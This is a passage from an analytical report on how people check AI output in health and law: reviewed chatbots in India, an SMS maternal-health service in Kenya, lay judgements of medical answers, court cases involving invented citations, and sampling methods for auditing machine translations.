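ASHAs over-relied on the bot even though their training before the trial had warned them that it might be wrong. Earlier research found similar over-reliance. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes a study by Okolo and colleagues, from before large language models, in which ASHAs often treated AI output as infallible. In a more recent study by Wadhwa and colleagues, ASHAs preferred chatbot answers told as stories, but the stories led them to rely on the answers uncritically in ambiguous cases.

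Patients then rely on the ASHA. Two women were afraid that a contraceptive injection would make them infertile. An ASHA showed them the bot's answer that it would not, and both came for the injection the next morning. The same ASHA played an answer about protecting newborns from heat to 16 or 17 colleagues. If an answer like that were wrong, a later correction would reach only her phone, not the phones of the colleagues who had heard it.

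### Checking every answer at an eye hospital

CataractBot, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, has a person review every answer. It serves patients at an eye hospital in Bangalore and the relatives or friends who accompany them. Users can write or speak to it in English, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil or Telugu. The bot replies within seconds and attaches a question mark to show that nobody has checked the answer yet (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, *CataractBot*, 2024).

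A doctor then receives medical questions, and a patient coordinator receives practical ones, such as when to arrive. If the reviewer approves the answer, the question mark becomes a green tick. If not, the question mark becomes a red cross, and the user gets a message to wait for a correction. The reviewer writes a rough note, and GPT-4 uses it to write a new answer, which the user receives with a tick. After three hours without a review, the system alerts a second person.

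The hospital considered holding answers back until someone had checked them. Staff decided against this because they thought patients who had to wait would phone repeatedly or search the internet.

Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, followed the same system for 24 weeks. The table compares the three deployments.

| | ASHABot | CataractBot pilot | CataractBot, 24 weeks |
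|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 ASHAs | 49 patients and attendants | 318 patients and attendants |
| Reviewers | 15 nurse-midwives | 4 doctors, 2 coordinators | 5 doctors, 2 coordinators |
| Length | 107 days | 8 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Questions | 1,612 | 312 | 1,797 |
| Answered by the bot | 84% | about 82% | about 87% |
| Marked wrong or incomplete | No routine review | 29% | 18% |
| Average delay | 59 hours | 163 minutes | 160 minutes |

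The 18 percent overstates how often CataractBot misled anyone, because nearly half of the replies marked wrong or incomplete were "I don't know". Reviewers rejected about one in ten of the other replies. Most corrections added missing information, and the researchers found only five replies with invented content. Reviewers accepted 66 percent of answers unchanged in the first four weeks and 85 percent in the last four, after the hospital had added many corrections to the knowledge base.

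Doctors left only 1 percent of medical questions unreviewed, a far better record than ASHABot's nurse-midwives had. The doctors were checking answers for their own hospital's patients, one estimated that each answer took 15 to 20 seconds, and each correction could save them work later. Review was less complete when corrections would not save work. Coordinators never reviewed a quarter of the practical questions, many of which were about an individual patient's surgery time and could not improve the knowledge base.

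### What users made of the question mark and the tick

Several users in the pilot said they trusted an answer only once the tick appeared. One attendant said their father, who used the bot in Tamil, had understood the marks without an explanation. Others overlooked the small tick until they received a separate message saying that an expert had checked the answer.

Some people with urgent questions looked up the unverified answer on Google instead of waiting for a review. One attendant, who had to give eye drops every two hours, pointed out that a review was useless if it took longer than that. Four users said that they trusted the bot's unverified replies less after a doctor had marked one with a red cross and corrected it, which suggests that they learned some caution from the marks. ASHABot had no such marks, and ASHAs' trust in it grew with use.

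This is encouraging, but it comes from interviews, and neither CataractBot study measured how often users acted on an answer before it was reviewed. Much of the testimony also came from attendants, who were mostly well educated. Twelve patients in the pilot could not take part themselves because they had no smartphone or WhatsApp, and they are probably among those who would struggle most to check an answer. Two patients with low literacy wrote to the bot as if to a person, and one of them told it when the family would leave home for the hospital. Someone who thinks a person is replying may see no reason to wait for a tick.

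Symbols help people who read little, but only if they look at the screen. Someone who plays the audio answer and puts the phone away may miss both the question mark and the later cross. A spoken warning at the start of the recording and a second recording when the correction arrives would suit such users better.

It is also unclear how much such users want to speak to a chatbot rather than type. In the pilot, patients who chose an Indian language sent 26 voice messages and typed only eight. In the larger deployment, voice made up 5 percent of all messages, and Sachdeva and colleagues found no link between education and the use of voice. A researcher had introduced the pilot's users to the bot in person, which may have encouraged them to try it. In the larger deployment, busy coordinators were responsible for introducing the bot, and 84 percent of users chose English.

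### Questions that the software misheard

In the larger deployment, the bot answered "I don't know" to 27 percent of voice questions, about twice the rate for all questions. After a refusal, the user at least knows that something went wrong. It is worse when the bot mishears a question in a way that still makes sense, because it then answers the wrong question. If it hears "two months" as "ten months", its reply about a vaccine may be correct for a ten-month-old baby, and a nurse who sees only the text would approve it.

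ASHABot's developers added a transcript of the voice message to each "I don't know", so that the ASHA could see any transcription errors and try again. The bot's answers came without a transcript, so errors in those cases were harder to spot. Seeing the mistakes also made some ASHAs more careful. One who usually spoke to the bot took her vaccine questions to her nurse-midwife because she feared it would misunderstand her. A user who cannot read would need the bot to repeat the question aloud and ask whether it was right.

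Recordings helped the nurse-midwives too. When the software turned *vajan* (weight) into *bhajan* (a devotional song), they listened to the original and answered correctly. But they disliked playing audio in public, and one ignored a question about the "BCC" vaccine because she assumed it was a vaccine she had not heard of. The ASHA had asked about BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine. CataractBot's doctors had only the English text, so they could not have recovered the word.

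### Late corrections and mistaken reviewers

CataractBot's users waited an average of 163 minutes before a reviewer rejected an answer. The correction usually followed within two minutes, so almost all of the delay came from doctors being in surgery or away from their phones. Faster typing or better correction software would hardly help. Having another doctor on duty might help, but more than half of the medical questions had already waited long enough for the system to alert a second doctor.

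A three-hour wait is harmless for advice on washing one's hair next week but may be too long for a patient deciding whether to eat before an operation. The bot could hold back answers to a short list of dangerous questions, such as those about doses, and answer the rest at once. Ramjee and colleagues suggest giving only checked answers in high-risk settings like cancer treatment, and warn that long waits could drive users elsewhere.

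A tick is also only as reliable as the reviewer who gives it. In the pilot, the senior surgeon who maintained the knowledge base approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the bot gave it to three users. Doctors also contradicted one another. One approved the advice to wait ten days after surgery before washing hair, another changed it to two weeks, and both versions entered the knowledge base. The bot then gave users conflicting advice, which doctors kept correcting to match their own preferences.

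GPT-4 wrote the corrected answers from the doctors' notes, and these answers carried a tick even though the doctors had not seen the final text. Sachdeva and colleagues checked 60 of them and found that GPT-4 had used the correction properly in every one. This is reassuring, but if GPT-4 failed 5 percent of the time, a sample of 60 would still show no failures about one time in twenty.

Expert review might not improve the average answer. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected more than 5,000 questions from community health workers in Rwanda for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings*. AI answers were generally better than those of local clinicians, although they were slightly worse in the local language. This is a good argument against making an ASHA wait two days for three nurse-midwives, but a weaker one against having them check the chatbot's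 answers, because a reviewer who would write a worse answer may still recognise a dangerous one.

### Fifteen thousand questions a day in Kenya

PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, shows how growth affects expert review. The Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health runs it in English and Swahili. It started by sending appointment reminders, but women wrote back with questions. At first, a single agent sorted and answered up to 100 a day, according to a customer story by its cloud supplier AWS. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the service was receiving 15,000 a day by September 2026.

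Software now reads each message first and assigns it a topic and a level of urgency. *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, Hamilton's account for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds part of the work, reports that the service receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day. AI answers about 70 percent of them within minutes, and about a dozen nurses handle the rest, which are urgent or complex. A trial report, *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, gives a higher automated share, roughly 86 percent, and reports that staff respond to high-priority cases within a minute.

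The nurses in these accounts answer the questions that the software passes to them, but they do not review its automatic replies. The service has therefore kept expert help as it has grown, but experts no longer review every answer. For urgent cases, that help comes far faster than in either Indian project. Hamilton describes two women with alarming symptoms whom the service advised to go to hospital. Nurses then phoned them to make sure they had received treatment.

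The nurses have little time to check the other answers. Thirty percent of 11,000 questions is 3,300 a day, or 275 for each of twelve nurses, which leaves less than two minutes per question in an eight-hour shift, even with no breaks or days off. Checking the other 7,700 answers at 20 seconds each would take about 43 hours a day, or more than five extra full-time shifts. Jacaranda might be able to pay for those shifts, but each nurse would have to approve or reject 1,440 answers per shift, nearly all of them correct, and would probably stop reading closely.

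Safety now depends mostly on how well the model sorts messages. Jacaranda's director of technology told Hamilton that it classifies questions by type and urgency with 90 to 93 percent accuracy, which implies between 700 and 1,200 misclassified messages a day. Most of these errors may be harmless, such as a question about food filed under exercise. But if 5 percent of 11,000 daily messages are urgent and the software classifies a tenth of those as routine, 55 women a day with an urgent problem would get an automatic reply instead of a nurse's. A separate accuracy figure for urgent messages would be much more useful than the overall one.

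Jacaranda also monitors the service as a whole. By November 2026 it had reached 4.4 million mothers in four countries, according to *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026). Staff follow a "Health Score" that includes the share of messages delivered and the share of incoming questions resolved. The score helped them catch problems in Ghana. Such figures can readily reveal a broken connection or a growing queue, but they are poor at detecting bad advice, since a wrong answer can arrive on time and be counted as resolving the question.

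Auditing a sample of answers would take less time than reviewing all of them. A nurse who checked 100 randomly chosen automatic answers a day, at three minutes each, would need five hours. Suppose the system always gives the same wrong answer to a question that makes up one in 1,000 of those it handles automatically. The nurse would see that answer about three times a month, and about 230 women would receive it in that time.

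## Medical and legal answers read by people without training

Unlike ASHAs (community health workers in India), who have a few weeks of training and can consult a nurse-midwife, most people who ask a chatbot about a headache or a lease have no relevant training and no expert to consult.

### Ninety medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how well laypeople judge medical answers. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Based on those ratings, the researchers classed 56 percent of the AI answers as accurate and the rest as inaccurate. They then picked 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 of the doctors'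 answers.

The three experiments each had about 100 online participants. Every participant read ten questions with one answer apiece, drawn at random from the 90.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Their accuracy was near chance: they were right about 50 percent of the time for doctors' answers and for inaccurate AI answers, and 53 percent of the time for accurate AI answers. Their confidence averaged close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

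In the second, participants did not know where the answers came from. They said whether each was valid and rated it in other ways on a five-point scale.

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
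| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

In the first three rows, the accurate AI answers did significantly better than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones did about as well as them. In the last three rows, no difference was significant, so participants said they would follow inaccurate AI advice about as readily as a doctor's.

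Participants called slightly more of the accurate answers valid than of the inaccurate ones, but this would hardly help a patient. Suppose she asks GPT-3 100 questions, gets 56 accurate answers and 44 inaccurate ones, and discards those that seem invalid to her. At the participants' rates, she would keep 53 accurate answers and 38 inaccurate ones, so the inaccurate share would fall from 44 to 42 percent. Her verdicts would have an AUROC of (0.95 + 0.13)/2, or 0.54. People who judged a model's exam answers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues did little better.

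One of the questions was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. That answer is short, clear and cautious, and a reader would have to know what the operation is for to see that anything is wrong with it.

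The doctors' answers were also badly written. One, on how to tape a football player's fingers, has several misspellings, and another begins by repeating the patient's question. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for accurate AI answers and 4.48 for inaccurate ones. They may therefore have preferred the AI answers largely because they were better written.

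### How bad were the inaccurate answers?

The label "inaccurate" covers a lot. An answer could earn it with three maybes and a yes, without any physician calling it wrong.

The physicians also knew that they were rating an AI. Shekar and colleagues had three of the four also rate the doctors' answers, and those three scored the AI significantly lower on accuracy than the doctors. Six other physicians, who did not know who had written each answer, found no significant difference. Some of the 44 percent were probably acceptable answers that a sceptical physician had marked down, and a layperson who accepted one of those made no mistake.

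This weakens the finding that people would have followed harmful advice, but it does not suggest that they could judge medical content. Their ratings barely distinguished the two groups of answers, and their guesses about authorship were no better than chance. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, and most were between 18 and 49. Someone with a real lump or a sick child might well read more carefully, though it is unclear what they would look for.

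Today's models make far fewer medical errors than GPT-3 did, which protects patients more than any plausible improvement in patients' ability to judge the answers. But a reader who accepts 87 percent of weak answers will probably accept most of the remaining errors.

### Undetected errors and poor questions

The participants in those experiments read questions that other people had written, but people at home write their own and can make mistakes before the model responds. A randomised Oxford study of about 1,300 participants, published by Bean and colleagues in 2026, examined the gap between models' knowledge and the conclusions their users reached.

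A gap of that kind can have at least two causes. The model may give a wrong answer that the user doesn't notice, or the user may leave out a symptom or ask about the wrong thing when the model could have answered correctly. The ratings by laypeople are relevant only to the first cause.

In law, too, people without lawyers often describe their problems in lay terms or start from popular misconceptions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that a model accepts the mistaken premise and builds its answer on it. For example, a tenant might ask how many days she has to move out after her landlord told her to leave. If a spoken notice has no legal force where she lives, the useful answer is that she doesn't have to leave yet. A model that only gives the usual notice period harms her by confirming her mistaken belief that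 she does.

A lawyer who saw only the notice period in the answer would approve it. To catch the problem, the lawyer would also need to see the question and know what to ask the tenant next.

### More than two thousand court decisions

Nobody keeps a public list of bad medical answers that patients believed, but there is something close to one for law. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and some in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 such decisions by late November 2026.

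Most of these cases come from people without a lawyer. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885, or 59 percent, involved people representing themselves. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found nearly the same proportion, with 160 cases involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers. Separate collections give higher shares in the UK and Australia. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally counted 64 percent of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, reported 78 percent of 87 Australian cases in which courts noted AI use.

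These shares cover only people who were caught, so they can't show whether a person without a lawyer is more likely than a lawyer to file an invented case. That would require knowing how many filings involve AI, and the number is evidently large. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined federal complaints filed without a lawyer. Those whose style suggested AI use had more citations to check than the rest and came disproportionately from first-time filers.

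The number of new cases has been falling recently. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 partway through the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models of the free ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented, or that attached one case's name to another's reference, fell from around 25 percent in early models to 1.23 percent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors occur independently, a document with twenty citations has a 22 percent chance of containing at least one bad citation at the 1.23 percent rate, and a 74 percent chance at the 6.57 percent rate.

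Newer models may well have brought the rate down again. But the number of cases caught, like the number of complaints, depends on how easy the errors are to notice. A federal appeals court observed in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Those are harder to spot than a case that does not exist.

### Mata v. Avianca

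The best-known entry in the database involves two New York lawyers whose client was suing the airline Avianca over an injury. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim. The lawyers needed federal decisions to oppose the motion, but their research subscription covered few, so they used ChatGPT. According to Charlotin, their submission relied on at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations.

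When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written the copies too, and they contained further false citations. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, mainly because of how they behaved after the cases were questioned.

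They were trained lawyers, but without the federal records they were in much the same position as novices. They also made a mistake that novices could easily make: they asked the same model for proof, even though a model that has invented a case can also invent its text.

A month earlier, an appeal court in Western Australia had dismissed an appeal by a man named Nash, who was representing himself, possibly with help from ChatGPT. He wanted to move criminal proceedings to another state, and the authorities he cited were fictitious. The court also found that his submissions did not coherently explain how the trial judge had gone wrong. Anyone with access to a good legal database could have discovered that the authorities were fictitious, but recognising the problem with his argument took judges who understood criminal appeals.

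### Why courts notice

Most users of AI, including patients who ask a chatbot for advice, have nobody whose job is to challenge its answers. In a lawsuit, the opponent wants the argument to fail, usually has a lawyer with access to the records, and receives a copy of every filing. The judge must then decide whether the cited cases support the argument. In the lawyers' cases that Pfefferkorn analysed, opposing counsel, the court or both identified the errors, though she does not say how often each did.

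This checking is expensive, and the cost falls unfairly on the opposing party. Companies facing AI-assisted lawsuits from people without lawyers now pay to find out whether the cited cases exist and support the claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation Requires Early In-House Scrutiny* (2026).

Checking by lawyers and judges can also fail. The Star's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a Mississippi case in which lawyers on both sides filed AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent cases. Judges use AI too. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes a list of 1,345 incidents, 16 of which involve judges. In the lower courts and tribunals where many AI cases arise, there may be no lawyer on either side, which leaves the judge as the only check.

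### What can be looked up

An American case citation works like a shelf mark. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 in the second series of the *Federal Reporter*. Either a case begins there or it does not, and a person with no legal training can find out. The name has to match as well. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at that reference, which really belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

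Other legal errors take more work to find. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts errors by what would catch them. A free lookup tool exposes an invented case. Someone has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the point. If a higher court has overturned the cited case, a commercial service that tracks later decisions will usually show this. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice an unnecessary concession in the brief or the omission of the client's best argument.

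A lookup works because there is an independent record of the cases courts have decided, but there is no such record of the arguments a particular tenant ought to have made. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these flaws can lose even if every case it cites is real. The opponent has no reason to point out the missing argument, and the litigant may never learn that there was one. An invented case often ends in a public reprimand, but if a model tends to make the same reasoning mistake in the same kind of dispute, the failure could be systematic and go unnoticed.

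Patients can similarly check some medical answers but not others. A patient can compare the usual dose of a drug with the leaflet in the packet, but she cannot look up whether her headache needs a scan, because that depends on her history and an examination.

### Links to sources

The simplest aid is to show users where an answer came from. Some legal research tools search a database, write an answer from the sources they find, and link to those sources. This reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which such tools gave false answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so at least 58 percent of the time. Both sets of figures predate current models.

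A link to a source helps only readers who open it and understand what it says. People who could not read a translation made better decisions when an aid gave them English text to compare. A court opinion is also in English, but a novice may mistake the judge's summary of the losing side's argument for the ruling.

It is also doubtful whether users look for more information when they most need it. In the medical experiment, participants were not significantly more likely to say they would do so after an inaccurate AI answer than after an accurate one.

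Canada offers a rough test of whether free records are enough. CanLII, a free website, has nearly complete coverage of Canadian court decisions since 2001, and Liu and colleagues quote a tribunal that thought checking a case there took only "a simple search". In the United States, the official federal system charges by the page and commercial services can charge up to $100 a query. Yet The Star reports that Charlotin's database had 173 Canadian entries in June 2026 and 1,116 American ones. Canada has roughly an eighth of the population, so it had slightly more cases per head. Many Canadians evidently did not do the search, even though it was free. The comparison does not prove that CanLII had no effect, because free records may also make it easier to catch people who do not check, and courts in the two countries publish differently.

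One likely reason is that people without lawyers often do not know that AI can make up cases, as American courts have repeatedly remarked, so they see no reason to check that a case exists.

### Automatic citation checks

Software could look up citations for litigants. CourtListener, a free archive run by the non-profit Free Law Project, lets anyone enter one citation at a time and see the case. A version for developers checks a whole document against more than 18 million citations, but it is of little use to a litigant unless someone builds it into an app.

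Liu and colleagues tested broader checkers, meant to find every kind of citation error. They took excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added AI-written summaries of rulings that they had checked by hand. Some models had only the text to judge from, while others could also search CourtListener and the web.

| Checker | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were right |
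|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no search | 43.5% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5, no search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search found 95 percent of altered quotations and 83 percent of misstated rulings, so software can do some of the careful reading that Hicks assigns to people. It found only 53 percent of wrong page references, largely because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers.

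The false alarms are a bigger problem for novices than for lawyers. About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were wrong, and the proportion would probably be higher in a brief with fewer errors than the test excerpts. A litigant without legal training can usually check whether a flagged case exists, but to check whether it supports her argument, she has to interpret the opinion, which she lacks the training to do. If she deletes everything the checker flags, she may remove her strongest legal authority.

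A "not found" result from CourtListener's free lookup does not prove that a citation is wrong. The test included 132 genuine citations that the lookup could not find. Gemini flagged 66 percent of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. A person using the lookup could make the same mistake.

A novice could also make the opposite mistake and take an invented case for a real one. A judge who condemns the use of an invented case usually names it in the decision, so a search for the name brings up a real court document. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a notice that the commercial legal database Lexis is adding to such decisions, which warns of "references to unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

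The experiment by Liu and colleagues tested only the software. A high detection rate doesn't show whether a person without a lawyer would run a checker, understand its report and file a better brief.

### Warnings

The New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* notes that AI tools already warn users not to rely on them for legal advice without confirmation from a qualified person. It also mentions a Missouri man without a lawyer who was fined $10,000 over AI-generated citations. A warning to consult a lawyer is not much use to people who turned to AI because they could not afford one.

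The third medical experiment gives some evidence on a milder kind of warning. Shekar and colleagues told participants, at random, that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. Participants trusted accurate AI answers significantly less when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a doctor, but the label made no significant difference for inaccurate answers. A useful warning would lower trust in inaccurate answers without lowering trust in accurate ones. ASHAs also came to over-rely on their chatbot, even though they had been told in training that it could be wrong.

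General warnings fail partly because they apply equally to every answer. A user who has seen the same notice above fifty good answers has learned to ignore it by the time a bad one appears. Warnings on particular answers would be better, but a system would need a working check or a reliable estimate of confidence to identify which answers need them.

### A second model's critique

A user can also ask another model, or the same one, to find the mistakes. This works much better when the model can look up records. In the table above, GPT-5 missed about 42 percent of the errors without search and about 16 percent with it. A model that relies only on its training may share the first model's factual errors, as panels of AI judges can.

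A clerk found invented quotations in a draft that Claude had written for a lawyer in Louisiana. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it or having anyone repeat the clerk's check. The judge, Jerry Edwards Jr, found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, according to The Star. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

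A novice who asks a second model to critique an answer gets another fluent answer that she cannot judge. If the models disagree, she at least knows to ask a person. Their agreement is informative only to the extent that the second model could have found an error, for instance because it opened the cited case. Showing her the passage from that case, including the sentence that supports or contradicts her argument, would help her more than telling her that the citation is correct.

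## The four checks applied to one translation error

Suppose a clinic sends 20,000 text messages a month in a language that nobody on its staff reads. Software translates them from English, usually well. But whenever a message tells a patient to take a tablet "every other day", the translation means "every day", which doubles the dose. This happens in 100 messages a month, or 0.5 percent. The translation reads naturally, so patients have no reason to question it. The error is a typical silent systematic failure, and the four checks differ greatly in their chances of finding it.

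### How many messages to read

The clinic could pay someone who knows both languages to compare a random sample of messages with the English originals. Let p be the share of messages that are faulty and n the number the reviewer reads. Each message is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n, and

chance of seeing the error at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.005 and n = 100, the chance is 39 percent. To find the sample that gives a 95 percent chance, the clinic can solve for n:

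n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.005) = 598, rounded up

Reviewers also overlook errors. If they miss one in five, the share of messages in which they would notice the fault drops from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, and the clinic must review 748 messages.

| Messages read | Chance of finding the error, perfect reviewers | Chance if reviewers miss one error in five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 33% |
| 300 | 78% | 70% |
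| 598 | 95% | 91% |
| 748 | 98% | 95% |

A clinic that read 100 messages a month would take about two and a half months on average to find the error, and would have sent about 250 wrong doses by then. Samples of 100 lines exposed the worst web text collections only because most of the lines in those collections were bad.

Seeing the error once is enough if someone follows it up. Clinic staff can search the English originals for "every other day" without knowing the other language, and they can ask the reviewer to read a few more of the translations.

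### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reviewer reads 100 messages and finds nothing wrong. If 3 percent or more of all messages were faulty, a sample of 100 would be clean at most about one time in twenty, since (1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05. The clinic can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3 percent. For a clean sample of n messages, the limit is roughly 3/n.

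Three percent of 20,000 messages a month is 600, six times as many as the clinic's software actually gets wrong. If reviewers miss one error in five, the limit rises to 3.7 percent.

For *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for AI agents, people checked 2,000 translated items, about a quarter of the total. A random sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of including at least one instance of an error that affects only 0.15 percent of items. *MAPS* gives a much higher threshold, inferring that the audit would almost certainly have detected any systematic error affecting more than about 2 percent of items. It bases this on the margin of error, which it calculates as 0.98/√2,000, or 2.2 percentage points. But a margin of error measures how precisely a sample estimates a share, not how likely the sample is to include an error at all.

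The same audit is much worse at detecting errors in a single language. If 200 of the checked items were in one language, an error would have to affect 1.5 percent of that language's items to have the same chance of appearing. The audit also recorded whether each item was still answerable, and a question with the wrong dose may still be answerable.

### Reading the dosing messages first

The reviewer can read fewer messages if the clinic knows which ones are dangerous. Suppose a tenth of them mention dosing, and all 100 faulty ones are in that tenth. The error rate among these 2,000 messages is then 5 percent, and the reviewer needs to read only ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or 59, for a 95 percent chance of finding the error. That is about a tenth as many as the reviewer would need to read when sampling from all the messages. Clinic staff can find the dosing messages themselves by searching the English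 text for words like "tablet" and "dose".

Dividing messages into groups and sampling each one separately is called *stratified sampling*. The results need weighting before the clinic can quote an overall error rate. Suppose the reviewer finds five faulty messages among 100 about dosing and two among 200 others. Lumping them together gives 7/300, or 2.3 percent, but dosing messages were a third of the sample and are only a tenth of what the clinic sends. The right estimate is

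0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%

The clinic could save more time by listing the distinct dosing phrases in its English messages and having the reviewer read one translation of each. One translation is enough to catch a phrase that the software always mistranslates. The reviewer would miss errors that depend on the rest of the sentence, and neither method helps if the dangerous error is outside the dosing instructions, for instance in the instructions for fasting before a blood test.

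### Checks that pass the phrase every time

A native speaker who reads only the translation will probably approve it, because "take one tablet every day" is a normal instruction, though a pharmacist who knew the drug might object.

A reference-free quality estimation model does compare the translation with the English, but scorers tend to be too generous when only one detail is wrong, as it is in this message. *Omnilingual MT* compared automatic scores with human judgements and found that a sentence with only its key word mistranslated often scored much higher than it should have. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) reports a similar weakness. When a translation gave an old word its modern meaning, only the version of the scorer MetricX-24 that could see a correct translation detected the error reliably. The reference-free version gave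 only a weak signal.

In tests in *M²PO* (2025), a large version of CometKiwi became much less reliable once the errors included partial omissions, while a scorer built on a general language model was hardly affected by partial errors in a related test for invented content. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on farm machinery manuals, notes that simple rules can find errors in numbers and units with high precision. The clinic should use such rules, but a rule that compares numbers would not catch this error because "every other day" contains no digits.

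As with the leaflet's micrograms, the translation model may assign full confidence to the wrong phrase. Back-translation through the same system may turn "every day" back into "every other day", which would hide the error. Another company's system might expose the error, unless it makes the same mistake.

### Reviewing only the low scores

In the earlier examples from translation scoring and chatbot confidence, reviewers found more errors when they read the lowest-scoring outputs. A clinic might therefore give its reviewer the 1,000 lowest-scoring messages each month. If all 100 faulty messages score above the cut-off, the reviewer will never find any of them, despite reading far more than the 598 messages that a random audit needs.

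The reason is clear from another form of the audit formula. If each of the 100 faulty messages has a chance π of reaching the reviewer, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − π)^100

A random audit of 600 messages gives each message a 3 percent chance of selection, and the formula then gives a 95 percent chance of catching the error. If the reviewer reads only low-scoring messages, π is zero for the messages that contain the error, because their scores are not low. The chance of catching the error is then also zero, however many low-scoring messages the reviewer reads. Some of the review must therefore be random, so that every message can be selected.

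A clinic that had capacity for 600 readings might choose 300 of the lowest-scoring messages, 100 random dosing messages and 200 random messages from the rest. It would be over 99 percent likely to find the dosing phrase. The 200 random messages alone would give it a 63 percent chance of finding an unforeseen error that affected 0.5 percent of the messages they were drawn from.

*How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) tests methods for choosing which outputs to send to human raters when the goal is to rank systems. It tests them on 33 past translation contests, keeping between 5 and 50 percent of the items. A selection that ranks systems well can still leave out the one phrase that a clinic needs to find.

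### Correcting a cheap score with a human sample

Besides finding particular errors, the clinic may want to know what share of its messages are wrong. An AI judge can read all 20,000, but its verdicts may be too lenient or too strict. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to correct such verdicts with a small sample that people have also judged.

Let f be the judge's verdict on a message and Y the human verdict, each 1 for faulty and 0 for sound. People have read n messages, and the judge alone has read the other N. The estimate is

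error rate = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)

The first sum covers the N messages that only the judge has read, and the second covers the n messages that both have read. The second term is the judge's average bias, which the formula subtracts.

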